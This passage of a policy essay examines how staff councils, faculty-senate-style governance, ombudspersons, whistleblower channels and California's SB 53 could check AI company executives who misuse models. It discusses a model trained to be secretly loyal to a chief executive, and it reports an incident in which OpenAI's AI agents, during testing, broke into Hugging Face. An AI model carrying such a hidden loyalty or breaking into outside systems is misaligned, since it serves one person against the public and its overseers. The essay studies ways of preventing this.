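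An AI company could hardly narrow pay gaps like this and keep its leading researchers, since Meta reportedly offered some of them more than $100 million in 2025. With such large pay gaps, full employee control would probably lead to constant fights over money. Automation would also cause conflict, because the people who build a model that replaces the support staff may own large stakes in its success.

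John Lewis is harder for Hansmann's theory to explain. Its shelf-stackers, lorry drivers and managers have little in common, and the highest earner may receive up to 75 times the average basic pay of an experienced non-manager, yet the Partnership has lasted for almost a century. Hansmann could reply that the staff do not run it, because managers take the business decisions while the Council mainly asks questions and can dismiss the top executive as a last resort. But that would mean a very mixed workforce can share a narrow power over its leaders even if it could never agree on a business plan.

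At OpenAI, the staff's interests were about as similar as employees' interests ever get, which helped them defeat the board. Hansmann is concerned with the cost of running a firm, and similar interests do lower it. But when employees' common interest is the share price, they can quickly agree to protect an executive whom the public would want removed. For a check on misuse, having some staff with little or no equity would be an advantage, even if decisions took longer.

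### Outside capital

An even more basic problem with employee control is that the largest AI companies need far more money than their staff could supply. A new member of a Mondragon cooperative pays in roughly €15,000. If an AI company with 5,000 employees had to raise $50 billion from them, each would have to contribute $10 million. The money has to come from investors, who will want some control in return. John Lewis faced heavy criticism for considering up to £2 billion in outside capital.

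An AI company could separate the power to dismiss its chief executive from ownership. A trust like John Lewis's might hold a special class of shares with no right to profits and a vote only on whether to remove the chief executive for misusing the company's AI. An elected staff council would decide how to cast that vote. Investors would keep all their other rights and all of the returns. Some would object, though many have bought shares in companies where a founder's super-voting stock leaves them with no say over the chief executive.

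Council members would still own shares in the company, and would lose money if they exposed a scandal. The company could buy their shares at a fixed price when they took their seats, and pay them in cash while they served. But the staff who elected them would keep their own shares, and could replace a council that seemed too eager to investigate. Longer terms without re-election would reduce that pressure, but would make it harder for staff to remove a council that had grown too close to the chief executive.

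## University faculties and hospital medical staffs as checks on executives

Professors help to run American universities without owning any part of them, so they have no share price to protect. Doctors have a similar role in American hospitals. The usual argument for giving them this role is that executives and board members can't judge a chemistry course or an operation. An AI company's board has much the same difficulty judging a training run.

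### Who decides what in a university

The *Statement on Government of Colleges and Universities* (1966) is the standard account of how a university should divide authority. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) drew it up with an association of colleges and an association of governing boards. The other two commended it to their members, but it is a statement of principle that no university has to follow.

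Under the statement, the board keeps final authority but should limit its use of that authority. The board leaves administration to the president and deans, and teaching and research to the faculty.

| Decision | The faculty's part in it |
|---|---|
| Curriculum, teaching methods, research and degree requirements | Primary responsibility. The board or president should overrule the faculty only in exceptional circumstances, and should explain why |
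| Hiring, promotion, tenure and dismissal of professors | Primary responsibility. The board and president should disagree only rarely, for compelling reasons that they state in detail |
| Budget | A voice, with access to past, current and projected figures |
| Choosing a president | A joint search with the board |
| Dismissing a president | None |

An AI company that copied this division would give its researchers primary responsibility for how it trains and tests models. Executives could overrule them only rarely, and would have to give reasons. This is weaker than a veto, but it would make it harder for a chief executive to order researchers to train a secret loyalty into a model, because the executive would have to explain the order or break a rule that every engineer knew. The arrangement would fail once a model did the training, because there would be no researchers to overrule.

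The statement also calls for the president to pass the faculty's dissenting views to the board. It counts professors' public criticism of their own university among their rights as citizens, which the university should not restrict. The lifelong bans on criticism in OpenAI's exit agreements and in Google DeepMind's employment contracts would violate that principle.

At most universities, professors elect a faculty senate or council. The one at the University of Texas at Austin had at least 62 elected members and met every month, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). Its 25 committees did most of its work, and one of them helped set up an ombudsman's office.

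Faculty senates differ in what they can decide. The University of Kentucky's senate had authority over academic matters until 2024, while Purdue's had always been advisory, according to Purdue University's message to its staff, *Indiana Lawmakers exert control over university policy in 11th hour*. Harvard is only now creating its first senate, which will be purely advisory. Cikara, Enos and Weld (2026), in *FAS Should Fix the Faculty Senate*, fear that it will lack independence. They recall that Harvard's governing board ousted the university's president, Claudine Gay, six months into her term, although more than 700 professors had urged it not to. In 2023, about the same number of OpenAI employees signed a letter that got their chief executive reinstated, but they had threatened to leave together and had somewhere else to work.

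### Votes of no confidence

Professors who no longer trust a university president can hold a vote of no confidence. The faculty senate or the whole faculty votes on a resolution and publishes the result. The idea comes from parliaments, where such a vote can bring down a government. At a university the vote has no legal force, and the board decides whether the president stays.

University presidents often leave after a faculty no-confidence vote. The Chronicle of Higher Education found in 2022 that about 51% left within a year. LetsGoDU (2025), a blog about the University of Denver, gives the same percentage for 235 votes between 1989 and 2022. It also mentions a study of 57 votes in which 32 leaders (56%) were out of office within six months. Nietzel and Ambrose (2026), in *No-confidence votes in higher education are not just theatre*, looked at about 75 votes over five decades and found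 that most of the targeted leaders left.

Some of these presidents would have left without a vote. If presidents served six years on average, about 17% would leave in a given year, so a rate of 51% would be three times the normal one. But a financial crisis, for example, can both lead to a vote and cost a president the board's support, so the vote accounts for only part of the difference. *Exploring involuntary presidential turnover in American higher education*, which covers 1,029 presidential terms from 1988 to 2016, lists loss of the faculty's confidence and loss of the board's confidence as separate causes of forced departures.

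Who the president is also seems to affect whether a no-confidence vote leads to their departure. Banner (2025), in *Voting 'No Confidence' in the University President*, found that women who led public universities were significantly more likely than men to leave after a vote. It seems unlikely that the women had behaved worse, so a vote probably removes some presidents more easily than others for reasons unrelated to their conduct. At an AI company, a popular founder with a loyal board would presumably be among the hardest executives to remove.

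Boards can also ignore votes of no confidence. In April 2024, 93.1% of the professors who voted at Indiana University's Bloomington campus said they had no confidence in the president, Pamela Whitten. The chair of the trustees replied that Whitten would be president "for years to come". The next month, the University of Kentucky's senate voted no confidence in President Eli Capilouto, who had proposed stripping it of power. The trustees then adopted his plan, which replaced the senate with an advisory body.

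Even a successful vote against an executive may come too late to stop the executive's plans. Professors at the University of Nebraska-Lincoln held their first ever vote of no confidence in 2025, after failing to stop the chancellor, Rodney Bennett, from cutting programmes. Higher Ed Dive reports that Bennett resigned less than two months later, shortly after the governing board had approved the cuts. The vote may have led to his resignation, but it did not save the programmes. A vote by an AI company's staff could also come too late, with much worse consequences, since a model with a secret loyalty to the chief executive would still have it after the chief executive resigned.

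No-confidence votes at universities have become more common. There were an average of 15 a year between 2013 and 2017, five times the rate of 2000 to 2004, according to research cited by Higher Ed Dive. In a 2021 AAUP survey, 7.4% of 396 respondents said their institution had held one in the past three years, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education's *What’s Behind the Surge in No-Confidence Votes?* (2022). Sean McKinniss, a consultant who keeps a database of the votes, worries that people will stop taking them seriously if there are too many. Open letters from AI companies' staff could also lose their effect if they become too frequent.

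Nietzel and Ambrose, both former university presidents, call faculty no-confidence votes an essential check when leaders abuse their authority or deceive the campus. But they also think professors have sometimes voted too hastily, for instance over decisions that presidents had to make quickly during the pandemic. A vote can harden factions and make a compromise on the budget impossible. Sometimes, too, the president is only doing what the board asked.

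Professors also have interests of their own. When Ambrose led Henderson State University in Arkansas, its faculty executive committee voted no confidence in him in a week of major cuts. Thirteen of the committee's 15 members had lost their jobs. They may have been right about him, but their vote gave outsiders little evidence of it. A complaint from AI researchers about a chief executive who had just replaced them with a model would be weak evidence for the same reason, even if the chief executive was misusing the model.

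The two former presidents recommend giving professors voting seats on governing boards. Nietzel told Higher Ed Dive that administrators feared one professor who constantly demanded records and second-guessed them, but that the professor became an outstanding board member. This is only one anecdote, though it fits the German finding that employee directors do little of the harm critics predicted. A board would also need someone who keeps asking for records if its chief executive were hiding something.

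### Yeshiva and the price of authority

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four in *National Labor Relations Board v. Yeshiva University* (1980) that professors who share in running a private university can lose their right to bargain through a union.

A union at Yeshiva, a private university in New York, asked in 1974 to represent the full-time professors at ten of its 13 schools. The NLRB held an election, which the union won, but the university refused to bargain. It argued that its professors were managers, whom American labor law does not protect.

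Surprisingly strong evidence supported the university. The professors at each school in effect chose the courses, grading system and admission standards. Administrators at two of the schools said that nobody had vetoed an academic initiative there since at least 1968. One dean estimated that the university followed 98% of the faculty's hiring recommendations. When the director of another school proposed moving it to Brooklyn to attract students, the faculty rejected the idea and the school stayed in Manhattan.

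The NLRB's lawyers replied that professors are not aligned with management, because the university expects them to use independent professional judgment and does not assess them on how well they carry out management's policies. A union therefore could not divide their loyalty, the lawyers argued. The Court disagreed, reasoning that a university's business is education, so the professors' professional interests cannot be separated from the university's own. The professors decided what the university would produce, on what terms and for which customers, which in any other industry would make them managers. The Court held that an employer is entitled to the "undivided loyalty" of such people.

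The ruling matters for an AI company that wants to give its researchers real authority. The professors' role counted as more than advisory, even though the administration could overrule them, because it seldom did. Suppose a council of 20 senior researchers decides which models are ready for release, and executives overrule it once in every 50 decisions. The council's members would probably count as managers, even if its charter called its decisions recommendations.

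The second point, made in a footnote, is that the NLRB had been willing to treat employees as managers when they owned enough shares to have, as a group, a substantial voice in the company's affairs. Staff who won control of an AI company through their shares might therefore lose the legal right to organise against its executives.

Under the ruling, professors are not managers merely because they choose the content of their own courses or supervise their own research. Engineers who lead a project team also remain employees, despite having "substantial planning responsibility", if directing colleagues is a routine part of the project. A researcher who decides how to run an assigned experiment is therefore unlikely to be excluded as a manager, but could still be excluded as a supervisor.

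Many professors can do without the protection of labor law because they have tenure, which means the university can normally dismiss them only for serious reasons and through a set procedure. The Court pointed out that tenure shields professors from some of the penalties an industrial manager faces. A senior AI researcher on a powerful council would have neither tenure nor the protection of labor law. The company would need to provide protection by contract, for example by guaranteeing council members' pay and unvested shares for some years after they leave the council.

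The Court's idea of loyalty is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because employees owe loyalty to the company, not to its chief executive. A council that refused to release a model with a secret loyalty would be protecting the company as well as everyone else.

### The laws that cut faculty senates back

Professors at Yeshiva University had great power, but it came mostly from the university's own rules and habits. At public universities, professors' power also depends on state politicians, and in 2025 legislators in Texas and Indiana took away much of the formal power that professors had there.

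Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 37* (2025), which took effect that September, only a university's governing board may create a faculty senate, and the senate may only advise. Unless the board decides otherwise, the senate has at most 60 members, with at least two from each college. The president appoints one representative from each college and the faculty elects the rest, so the president can choose up to half the members. The president also picks the presiding officer from the senate's members, and can remove members on the recommendation of the provost, the university's chief academic officer.

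Smaller rules in the law limit the senate further. Elected members serve two years and must then wait two years before returning, whereas the president's appointees can serve six years in a row. The senate must record who attends any meeting on a vote of no confidence. It may not use university resources to publish statements on matters outside its advisory duties. Only the president, the provost or people they designate may take part in deciding professors' grievances. An AI company could copy these provisions almost word for word to keep a staff council too weak to check its executives.

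Texas universities responded to S.B. 37 in different ways. The University of Houston, the University of North Texas and Texas Tech kept their senates in a revised form, The Texas Tribune reports. The University of Texas let its presidents set up new advisory groups in place of the senates. Texas State let its senates lapse and later approved advisory bodies, according to Texas Scorecard. Texas A&M replaced its senates with councils. *A Statement on S.B. 37 from Chairman Robert Albritton* says these councils will give advice "aligned with our priorities". A former professor at San Antonio told The Paisano, a student newspaper, that groups the president appoints and controls will probably be expected to do what the president wants.

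Indiana's law, *Faculty governance organization actions* (Indiana Code, 2025), is a single sentence that makes everything faculty governance organizations do "advisory only". Republican legislators added it to the state budget in the last hours of the session, along with productivity reviews under which tenured professors can lose their jobs. They also gave the governor the power to appoint all of Indiana University's trustees and dismiss them at any time, and barred university employees from serving as trustees (Higher Ed Dive, 2025). Until then, alumni had elected three of the nine trustees.

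Indiana University also banned retired professors from its governing bodies. Two of the three who sued had won seats on the Bloomington campus's faculty council, and one was a former president of the council, according to Indiana Public Media (2025). A judge declined to suspend the ban, partly because the bodies are only advisory and the professors had therefore not shown that exclusion would cause them irreparable harm (B Square Bulletin's *Judge denies injunction in lawsuit by retired professors over IU governance ban*). Taking away the councils' power had thus made it harder for the professors to defend their membership in court.

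The ban removed some of the people best placed to criticise a president, since retired professors have no promotion to lose. An AI company could instead reserve a few seats on a staff council for former employees. They would understand the technology, and executives could not fire them. They would need to sell their shares first, and their knowledge would quickly go out of date.

Alabama's universities went further in 2026. Auburn's trustees dissolved the faculty senate in early June, when most professors were away from campus, and took full control of the curriculum, according to Whitford (2026), in *Auburn Faculty Protest Board's Curricular Overhaul*. Critics said the state law the trustees seemed to be following did not apply to Auburn. Several professors said colleagues were afraid to object in public because the university had fired employees over social media posts the year before.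 In August, the trustees of the University of Alabama's three campuses barred faculty senates from speaking for their universities and put every tenured professor under a five-year performance review (Everett, 2026, *UA System trustees put tenured professors under five-year review*).

Supporters of these laws have a serious argument, which is that taxpayers fund public universities and voters elect the governor who appoints the trustees, whereas nobody outside the university elects its professors. The Texas law forbids using shared governance to obstruct or delay necessary reforms, and professors protecting their own departments can certainly use it that way. But elected politicians have no comparable role in choosing an AI company's directors, so executives who abolished its staff council could not claim to be acting for the voters.

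The professors' formal powers depend on who wins elections, and political control can shift back. *Democrats’ Texas Takeover Could Reshape Boards and More* (Quinn and Whitford, 2026) reports that Democrats won Texas's top statewide offices and its House of Representatives in November 2026, which could change who sits on university boards.

### Why doctors' authority is harder to remove

The doctors of an American hospital form a self-governing medical staff with its own bylaws. The staff handles credentialing, the check of doctors' qualifications before they may treat patients there, and peer review, in which doctors examine the quality of one another's work. Professors do similar work when they recommend colleagues for appointment or tenure.

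Federal and accreditation rules require a hospital to have a formally organized medical staff, whereas Auburn's trustees could dissolve the faculty senate in a single meeting. A hospital board that dissolved its medical staff would put the hospital's accreditation and funding at risk, so executives who want to keep the hospital open have a reason to preserve the doctors' position.

A conflict in Ventura led California to pass a law in 2004 that favoured doctors on medical staff self-governance. In the Minnesota case *Medical Staff of Avera Marshall v. Avera Marshall* (2014), the medical staff sued the hospital in its own name.

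Doctors' licenses are a second source of independence, because a hospital can neither grant nor revoke them. If an executive tells a doctor to discharge a patient who is still in danger, the license makes it easier to refuse. The doctor can still practise elsewhere if the hospital ends the relationship, and the hospital cannot protect the license from the body that issued it if the doctor obeys.

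Doctors also have a professional code of duty to patients, who are outside the hospital's management. A doctor who objects to an order can cite a rule that long predates the dispute, and colleagues can recognise that rule without trusting the doctor's motives. An engineer who objects to an instruction for an internal model usually has to first persuade colleagues that the instruction is wrong.

American labor law's treatment of hospital professionals could help AI researchers keep the right to organize. As the Supreme Court explained in *Yeshiva*, the NLRB asks whether a decision is "incidental to" the treatment of patients or "in addition to" it. Nurses who direct others while caring for patients can remain ordinary employees, but the NLRB classed a clinical specialist who ran a hospital department as a manager. By analogy, an engineer who halts a training run as part of the work on it should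 keep the right to organize, while one who sits on a committee that approves every release might lose it.

### What AI researchers would need

AI researchers have none of these three supports. Nobody needs a license to train a model. Researchers can sign ethical principles, but no professional body can bar those who break them from the field. No outside body withdraws a developer's accreditation or funding because its researchers have lost their say in decisions. A council at an AI company would therefore be closer to a faculty senate than to a medical staff, and the company's executives could abolish it about as easily as Auburn's trustees abolished the faculty senate there.

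A few star researchers are scarce enough that a competitor will hire them if they leave, which gives them something like the independence of a medical license. But their scarcity doesn't give anyone a reason to fear obeying a bad order.

A real license could be designed to remain effective after automation. The law could require a licensed engineer to sign for every large training run, including any instructions that change whom the model obeys. A chief executive could let a model write all the code but would still need an engineer's signature, and the engineer could lose a career by approving a secret loyalty. The engineer would have to be able to see the instructions, or the signature would mean little. The chief executive would also look for the most compliant engineer, so the licensing body would have to check some of the approved runs itself.

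The third support would be easier to copy. A government that buys AI models could require, as a condition of sale, that the developer keep an elected staff body whose bylaws executives cannot change alone. A developer that broke this condition would lose revenue, much as a hospital does when it loses accreditation. But the government might be a partner in the misuse, and then it would not want to enforce the condition. An independent accreditor would be safer if enough customers refused to buy from companies without its approval.

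Professional self-government has well-known faults that would also appear in an AI company. Peer review can be weak because doctors may depend on the goodwill of the colleague they are reviewing, and may one day need leniency themselves. A profession that controls credentials can use them to keep out competitors or critics. AI researchers might go easy on a friend's risky experiment, or reject a contractor's warning because the contractor is not one of them. Including a few reviewers from other companies would reduce the leniency, though executives would object to showing their models to competitors.

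Committees are also slow. Nietzel and Ambrose attribute the rise in no-confidence votes partly to presidents who bypass shared governance when a crisis comes up quickly. AI executives could claim similar urgency nearly all the time, because they are racing competitors. A staff body could partly answer this objection by promising to decide within, say, three days, with the model's release on hold until then. If an order concerns whom a model obeys, it is hard to think of an honest reason why three days would be too long.

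## Safety councils, ethics boards and ombudspersons inside AI companies

No leading AI company is known to let an elected staff body delay a model's release. The companies have instead created oversight bodies whose members they choose. Google agreed to an ethics board when it bought DeepMind in 2014, and set up an outside council in 2019. OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee made up of board members. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, a senior employee who oversees its policy on catastrophic risks. None of these arrangements includes a seat for ordinary employees.

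| | DeepMind's ethics board | Google's outside council | OpenAI's committee | Anthropic's officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the members | Google and DeepMind's founders | Google | The board of the OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic |
| Who can abolish it | In practice, Google | Google | The same board, within limits that two states negotiated | Anthropic's board, by changing the policy |
| What it sees | Any future artificial general intelligence | Questions that Google brings to it | Safety practices in developing and deploying models | Test results, safeguards and staff reports of breaches |
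| Can it stop a release? | On paper, for the most advanced AI | No | Yes | Yes, by withholding approval |
| What it has done | Met once | Never met | Formally delayed two models | Disclosed minor breaches of the policy |
| Late 2026 | Defunct | Abolished | Active | Active |

### Google's two ethics boards

Lovely recounts that DeepMind's founders turned down an offer from Facebook that would have paid them about twice as much as Google's, partly because Mark Zuckerberg would not guarantee an independent ethics board. Google agreed that such a board would govern any artificial general intelligence DeepMind built, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The board's members included Google co-founder Larry Page, Elon Musk and Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival. Musk hosted its only meeting at SpaceX in 2015 and co-founded OpenAI, a competitor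 to DeepMind, a few months later.

It is unclear who controlled the board. Futurism, summarising an investigation by the magazine 1843, reports that Demis Hassabis and DeepMind's original team controlled it, but that is hard to reconcile with Page's membership. Google never published the agreement. Presumably only the founders could have enforced it, and they now worked for Google. They tried to break away in 2017 but stayed after Google raised their pay and their staff's.

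Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019 and abolished it nine days later, on 4 April. It had named eight outside members, planned four meetings that year, and promised a public report on the discussions (Walker, 2019, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*). Nearly 2,500 employees signed a petition to remove Kay Coles James, the president of a conservative think tank, from the council because of her positions on transgender people and immigrants, according to Common Dreams (2019). Another member declined to serve, Time reported.

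Google's employees thus had more influence over the council than it had over the company, but they gained no oversight from this because Google did not replace the council with anything comparable. Letting staff choose some members might have prevented the revolt, but the council still could not have made Google follow its advice.

DeepMind later relied on internal committees. According to Schuett's *How to Design an AI Ethics Board*, one of them played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. In demanding an independent ethics body, the London union is partly asking for what Google promised in 2014. Meta, Facebook's parent company, has bound itself more firmly. Its Oversight Board makes binding decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta pays for it through a trust whose money it cannot take back. But the board has no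 authority over Meta's AI models.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

When OpenAI created its safety committee in May 2024, Sam Altman was a member and the committee could only make recommendations. Altman left that September, and the committee gained the power to delay launches, Fortune (2024) reported. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. In 2025, the committee had four members and could halt a release it considered unsafe, according to Fortune (2025).

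The committee became harder to abolish in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a company controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had to approve the change. One of the 20 concessions they obtained was that the committee, which belongs to the Foundation's board, would oversee safety across the company. OpenAI would risk a conflict with both states if it took that power away, whereas Google only had to publish a short statement to end its council.

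Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, and that its requests for more data had delayed other models. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, quotes this testimony and calls it encouraging, but OpenAI has not said which models were involved or why.

The coalition is more worried about what the committee can see. The committee's members serve part time, and there is no public sign that they have their own staff. On 27 June 2026 OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by its AI agents to a test of the company's models, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents then broke into another company, Hugging Face. Nobody has said whether the committee knew of the earlier warnings. The models were in training and testing, so a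 power to halt releases would not have helped unless someone had told the committee much sooner.

An insider power grab would raise the same difficulty. The committee's authority covers "safety and security", which OpenAI has not publicly defined. An order to let the chief executive use an internal model without any record might count as a security matter, or the executives might call it ordinary business and never mention it to the committee. It also isn't known whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

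The Foundation's board appoints the committee, and almost all of that board's members, including Altman, also sit on the company's board. Kolter was the only exception until September 2026, when Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who has also tested models for the US government, joined the Foundation's board and the committee. OpenAI Foundation says he attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that the industry, OpenAI included, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. The committee therefore has at least one member who doubts the company's course and understands the technology, but he still needs someone inside the company to tell him what to look at.

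OpenAI also has a Safety Advisory Group of employees, which assesses how dangerous a model is and whether its safeguards are good enough. The group comes closest to giving staff a voice in releases, but the company's leaders appoint its members, rather than staff electing them. Internal teams are even easier to remove. OpenAI created a seven-person team in 2024 to promote its mission of benefiting all of humanity, but later disbanded it and moved its members elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

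### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic gives a similar task to one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the officer and the chief executive decide together whether a model's safeguards are strong enough for the company to train or release it. They must tell the board before going ahead. The officer also reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy. Anthropic has since revised the policy but kept the office.

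Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy to the officer anonymously. The officer must investigate and promptly tell the board about any breach that creates a serious risk of catastrophe. Reports about the officer go to a board member instead. The known results are modest. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had, among other things, finished one set of tests three days late. Admitting such small failures is a good sign, but it shows little about how the company would handle a large one.

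Both people who have held the post, Sam McCandlish and then Jared Kaplan, are co-founders of Anthropic. A co-founder understands the models and can refuse the chief executive more easily than a junior employee can. But a co-founder also has a lot of money in the company and a long friendship with its other leaders. An engineer who suspected several founders of acting together might reasonably not want to report it to one of them.

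The reporting channel also covers only breaches of the policy. The 2024 version dealt mainly with models that could help people make weapons of mass destruction or could automate AI research. A model secretly loyal to the chief executive might not breach any of the policy's terms, and so might not count as reportable "noncompliance".

### What an ombudsperson can do

An engineer with only a suspicion might prefer to talk to somebody who does not decide anything. The International Ombuds Association, the professional body for ombudspersons in companies and universities, has four standards for the role:

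- Independence: the ombudsperson works outside the normal chain of command, usually with access to the head of the organisation or its board, and holds no other post that could compromise the role.
- Impartiality: the ombudsperson does not take the side of the employee or of management.
- Informality: the ombudsperson does not carry out formal investigations, make binding decisions or accept formal complaints on the company's behalf.
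- Confidentiality: the ombudsperson does not reveal who came or what they said without permission, except where there is an imminent risk of serious harm.

Suppose three engineers on different teams each notice something odd about how the chief executive uses an internal model. None knows about the other two or has enough evidence for a complaint. If all three visit the ombudsperson, that person is the first in the company to see a pattern. With the engineers' permission, the ombudsperson could ask the head of security about it without naming anyone, or warn a board member that several people share the concern.

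An ombudsperson who may not investigate formally has no right to demand documents or set a deadline for an answer. If the head of security replies that the matter is confidential, the ombudsperson can only raise it with somebody else. If the office had investigative powers, a visit would start to look like a formal complaint, the company would have to keep records, and nervous employees would probably stop coming. A company that wants employees to keep coming and also wants answers needs a second office with the right to inspect its systems.

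The confidentiality that ombudspersons promise has limits. In *Carman v. McDonnell Douglas* (1997), a federal appeals court refused to recognise a special privilege for conversations with a company ombudsperson. An American court may therefore order a company to hand over its ombudsperson's notes, which is one reason ombudspersons try not to keep notes that identify the people who consult them.

### Employee concerns programs at nuclear plants

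American nuclear operators have decades of experience with a stronger kind of office. Most run an employee concerns program, which operates outside the normal chain of command, investigates safety concerns and tells the employee what it found. Workers can also go directly to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which bases inspectors at each plant and can order a reactor to shut down. Federal law has protected nuclear workers who report safety problems since 1978.

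The best-known failure happened at Millstone, a three-reactor nuclear plant in Connecticut. In 1992 an engineer, George Galatis, found that crews were moving hot fuel into a storage pool faster than the plant's license allowed. He pressed his managers for well over a year, then learned that Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff had known about the practice for years. Time magazine put him on its cover in March 1996. By the end of that month all three reactors were out of service.

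An NRC review found that the company had been hostile to employees who raised problems. In October 1996 the NRC ordered the company to hire an outside firm, subject to the NRC's approval, to oversee how it handled employees' concerns. Managers had a strong reason to cooperate, because the NRC made progress in handling these concerns a condition for restarting the reactors. One reactor restarted in 1998 and another in 1999, but the third never ran again. The NRC lifted the order in 1999.

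These improvements may not last or spread. In March 2016, two decades after Millstone, the NRC warned the Tennessee Valley Authority that reactor operators at its Watts Bar plant did not feel free to raise safety concerns, even though the plant had a concerns program. Such an office probably works mainly when an outside body can check it and penalize the company for ignoring it.

AI companies have no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspectors, whom a nuclear operator cannot remove. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, begun in November 2026, in which METR, Apollo Research and two other outside groups assess its models and monitoring from inside the company. Altman had promised outside researchers access like that of employees, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers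 worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI can also end the pilot.

Like doctors, nuclear workers also have written rules to cite, which AI engineers mostly lack. Galatis could point to the license limit that the crews had broken.

### Reporting channels at AI companies

OpenAI opened an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, in April 2024 and published its policy on raising concerns that October. OpenAI says its Compliance, Legal, Employee Relations and Security teams handle reports of misconduct, and that some reports go to the board's Audit Committee. The policy permits staff to report to government agencies and forbids retaliation. A later version adds a separate category for AI safety concerns, so employees can raise them without alleging that somebody broke a rule.

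Anthropic had three main channels for safety concerns in late 2025, according to *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. Answers from Anthropic and xAI in the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) show that both companies' whistleblowing policies were still private. But Anthropic told the institute whom its policy covers and how it protects confidentiality and outside reports. Transformer reported soon afterwards that Anthropic was about to publish the policy, which would make it the second large AI company to do so.

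The most common objection to OpenAI's channels is that they ran through the legal team. A company's lawyers represent the company, not the employee who talks to them. If an employee's report later leads to a lawsuit, the same department has to defend the company. A lawyer who reads a report about the chief executive may also answer to the chief executive. Lawyers have to be involved at some point, since a report can reveal a crime or a duty to notify a regulator, but someone else can read it first and decide whether it deserves an investigation.

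OpenAI has partly accepted this. Its revised policy makes the Compliance team the central coordinator, according to a preliminary review by AIWI, the whistleblower organisation. AIWI found that the new version at least partly met eight of its 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. But Compliance staff still work for the executives, so a report about the chief executive would be safer with a director such as Kolter.

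A good policy also does little if employees don't know about it or don't trust it. AIWI interviewed current and former insiders for *AI Companies* and found that many did not know about or understand their company's system. One expected that using it would bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. A former insider said managers would automatically learn that an employee had taken the whistleblowing training. AIWI gives no figures and is campaigning for change. People who talk to a whistleblower organisation are also probably less trusting than their colleagues. The interviews are therefore decent evidence that the problem exists, but not of how common it is.

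Companies could settle the question by publishing how many reports they receive and what happens to the people who make them. None of the six AI companies AIWI rated did so, whereas 54% of 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study published some statistics on their cases. A high number of reports need not reflect badly on a company. In a study AIWI cites of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American companies, firms with more reports had fewer government fines and serious lawsuits. Better-run firms may encourage more reports, so the reporting channels may not explain all of the difference.

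OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees around the start of October 2026 has probably affected trust more than any policy. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's independent audit of the Hugging Face incident. He says the company told him, only verbally, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Jasmine Wang says the stated reason for her firing was that she had opened an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting, and says she had asked the IT department to remove that access.

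According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), OpenAI says a thorough investigation found that all three fired safety researchers, including Mikita Balesni, had violated clear policies on sensitive information. The company denies punishing them for their views on safety. Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence.

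A week after they lost their jobs, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. Their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, says former colleagues are now afraid to speak and asks for clear rules on working with outside experts. Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them, colleagues who don't know where the limits are may decide to report nothing. One easy remedy, borrowed from German works councils, would be to require the company to give the Safety and Security Committee its reasons, and hear its view, before dismissing anyone who works on safety.

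### What California's SB 53 requires

Since January 2026, California law has required some of these channels. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its staff provisions protect "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

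A developer may not punish covered employees for reporting concerns, or bind them by contract to silence, if they have reasonable cause to believe that it has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, their own superiors or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons.

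Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. They must send monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken to the person who made the report, and share reports and responses with their officers and directors at least every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, they need not share it with that person. These rules make it harder for a legal department to suppress a report, because several people have to see it and the employee can tell when nothing is happening.

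But a report that arrives just after one quarterly update might not reach the directors for almost three months. The law also leaves out many people who might notice an abuse first. A security engineer may not count as a covered employee, and a contractor would not. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, defined employees more broadly, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a suspected crime or breach of regulations.

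The definition of catastrophic risk is an even bigger obstacle. It requires a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model must also help create a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user. A model that secretly obeys the chief executive is arguably under the control of both a human and its developer. An employee might do better to report a breach of the Act itself, such as misleading public statements by the company about how it manages catastrophic risk from its internal models.

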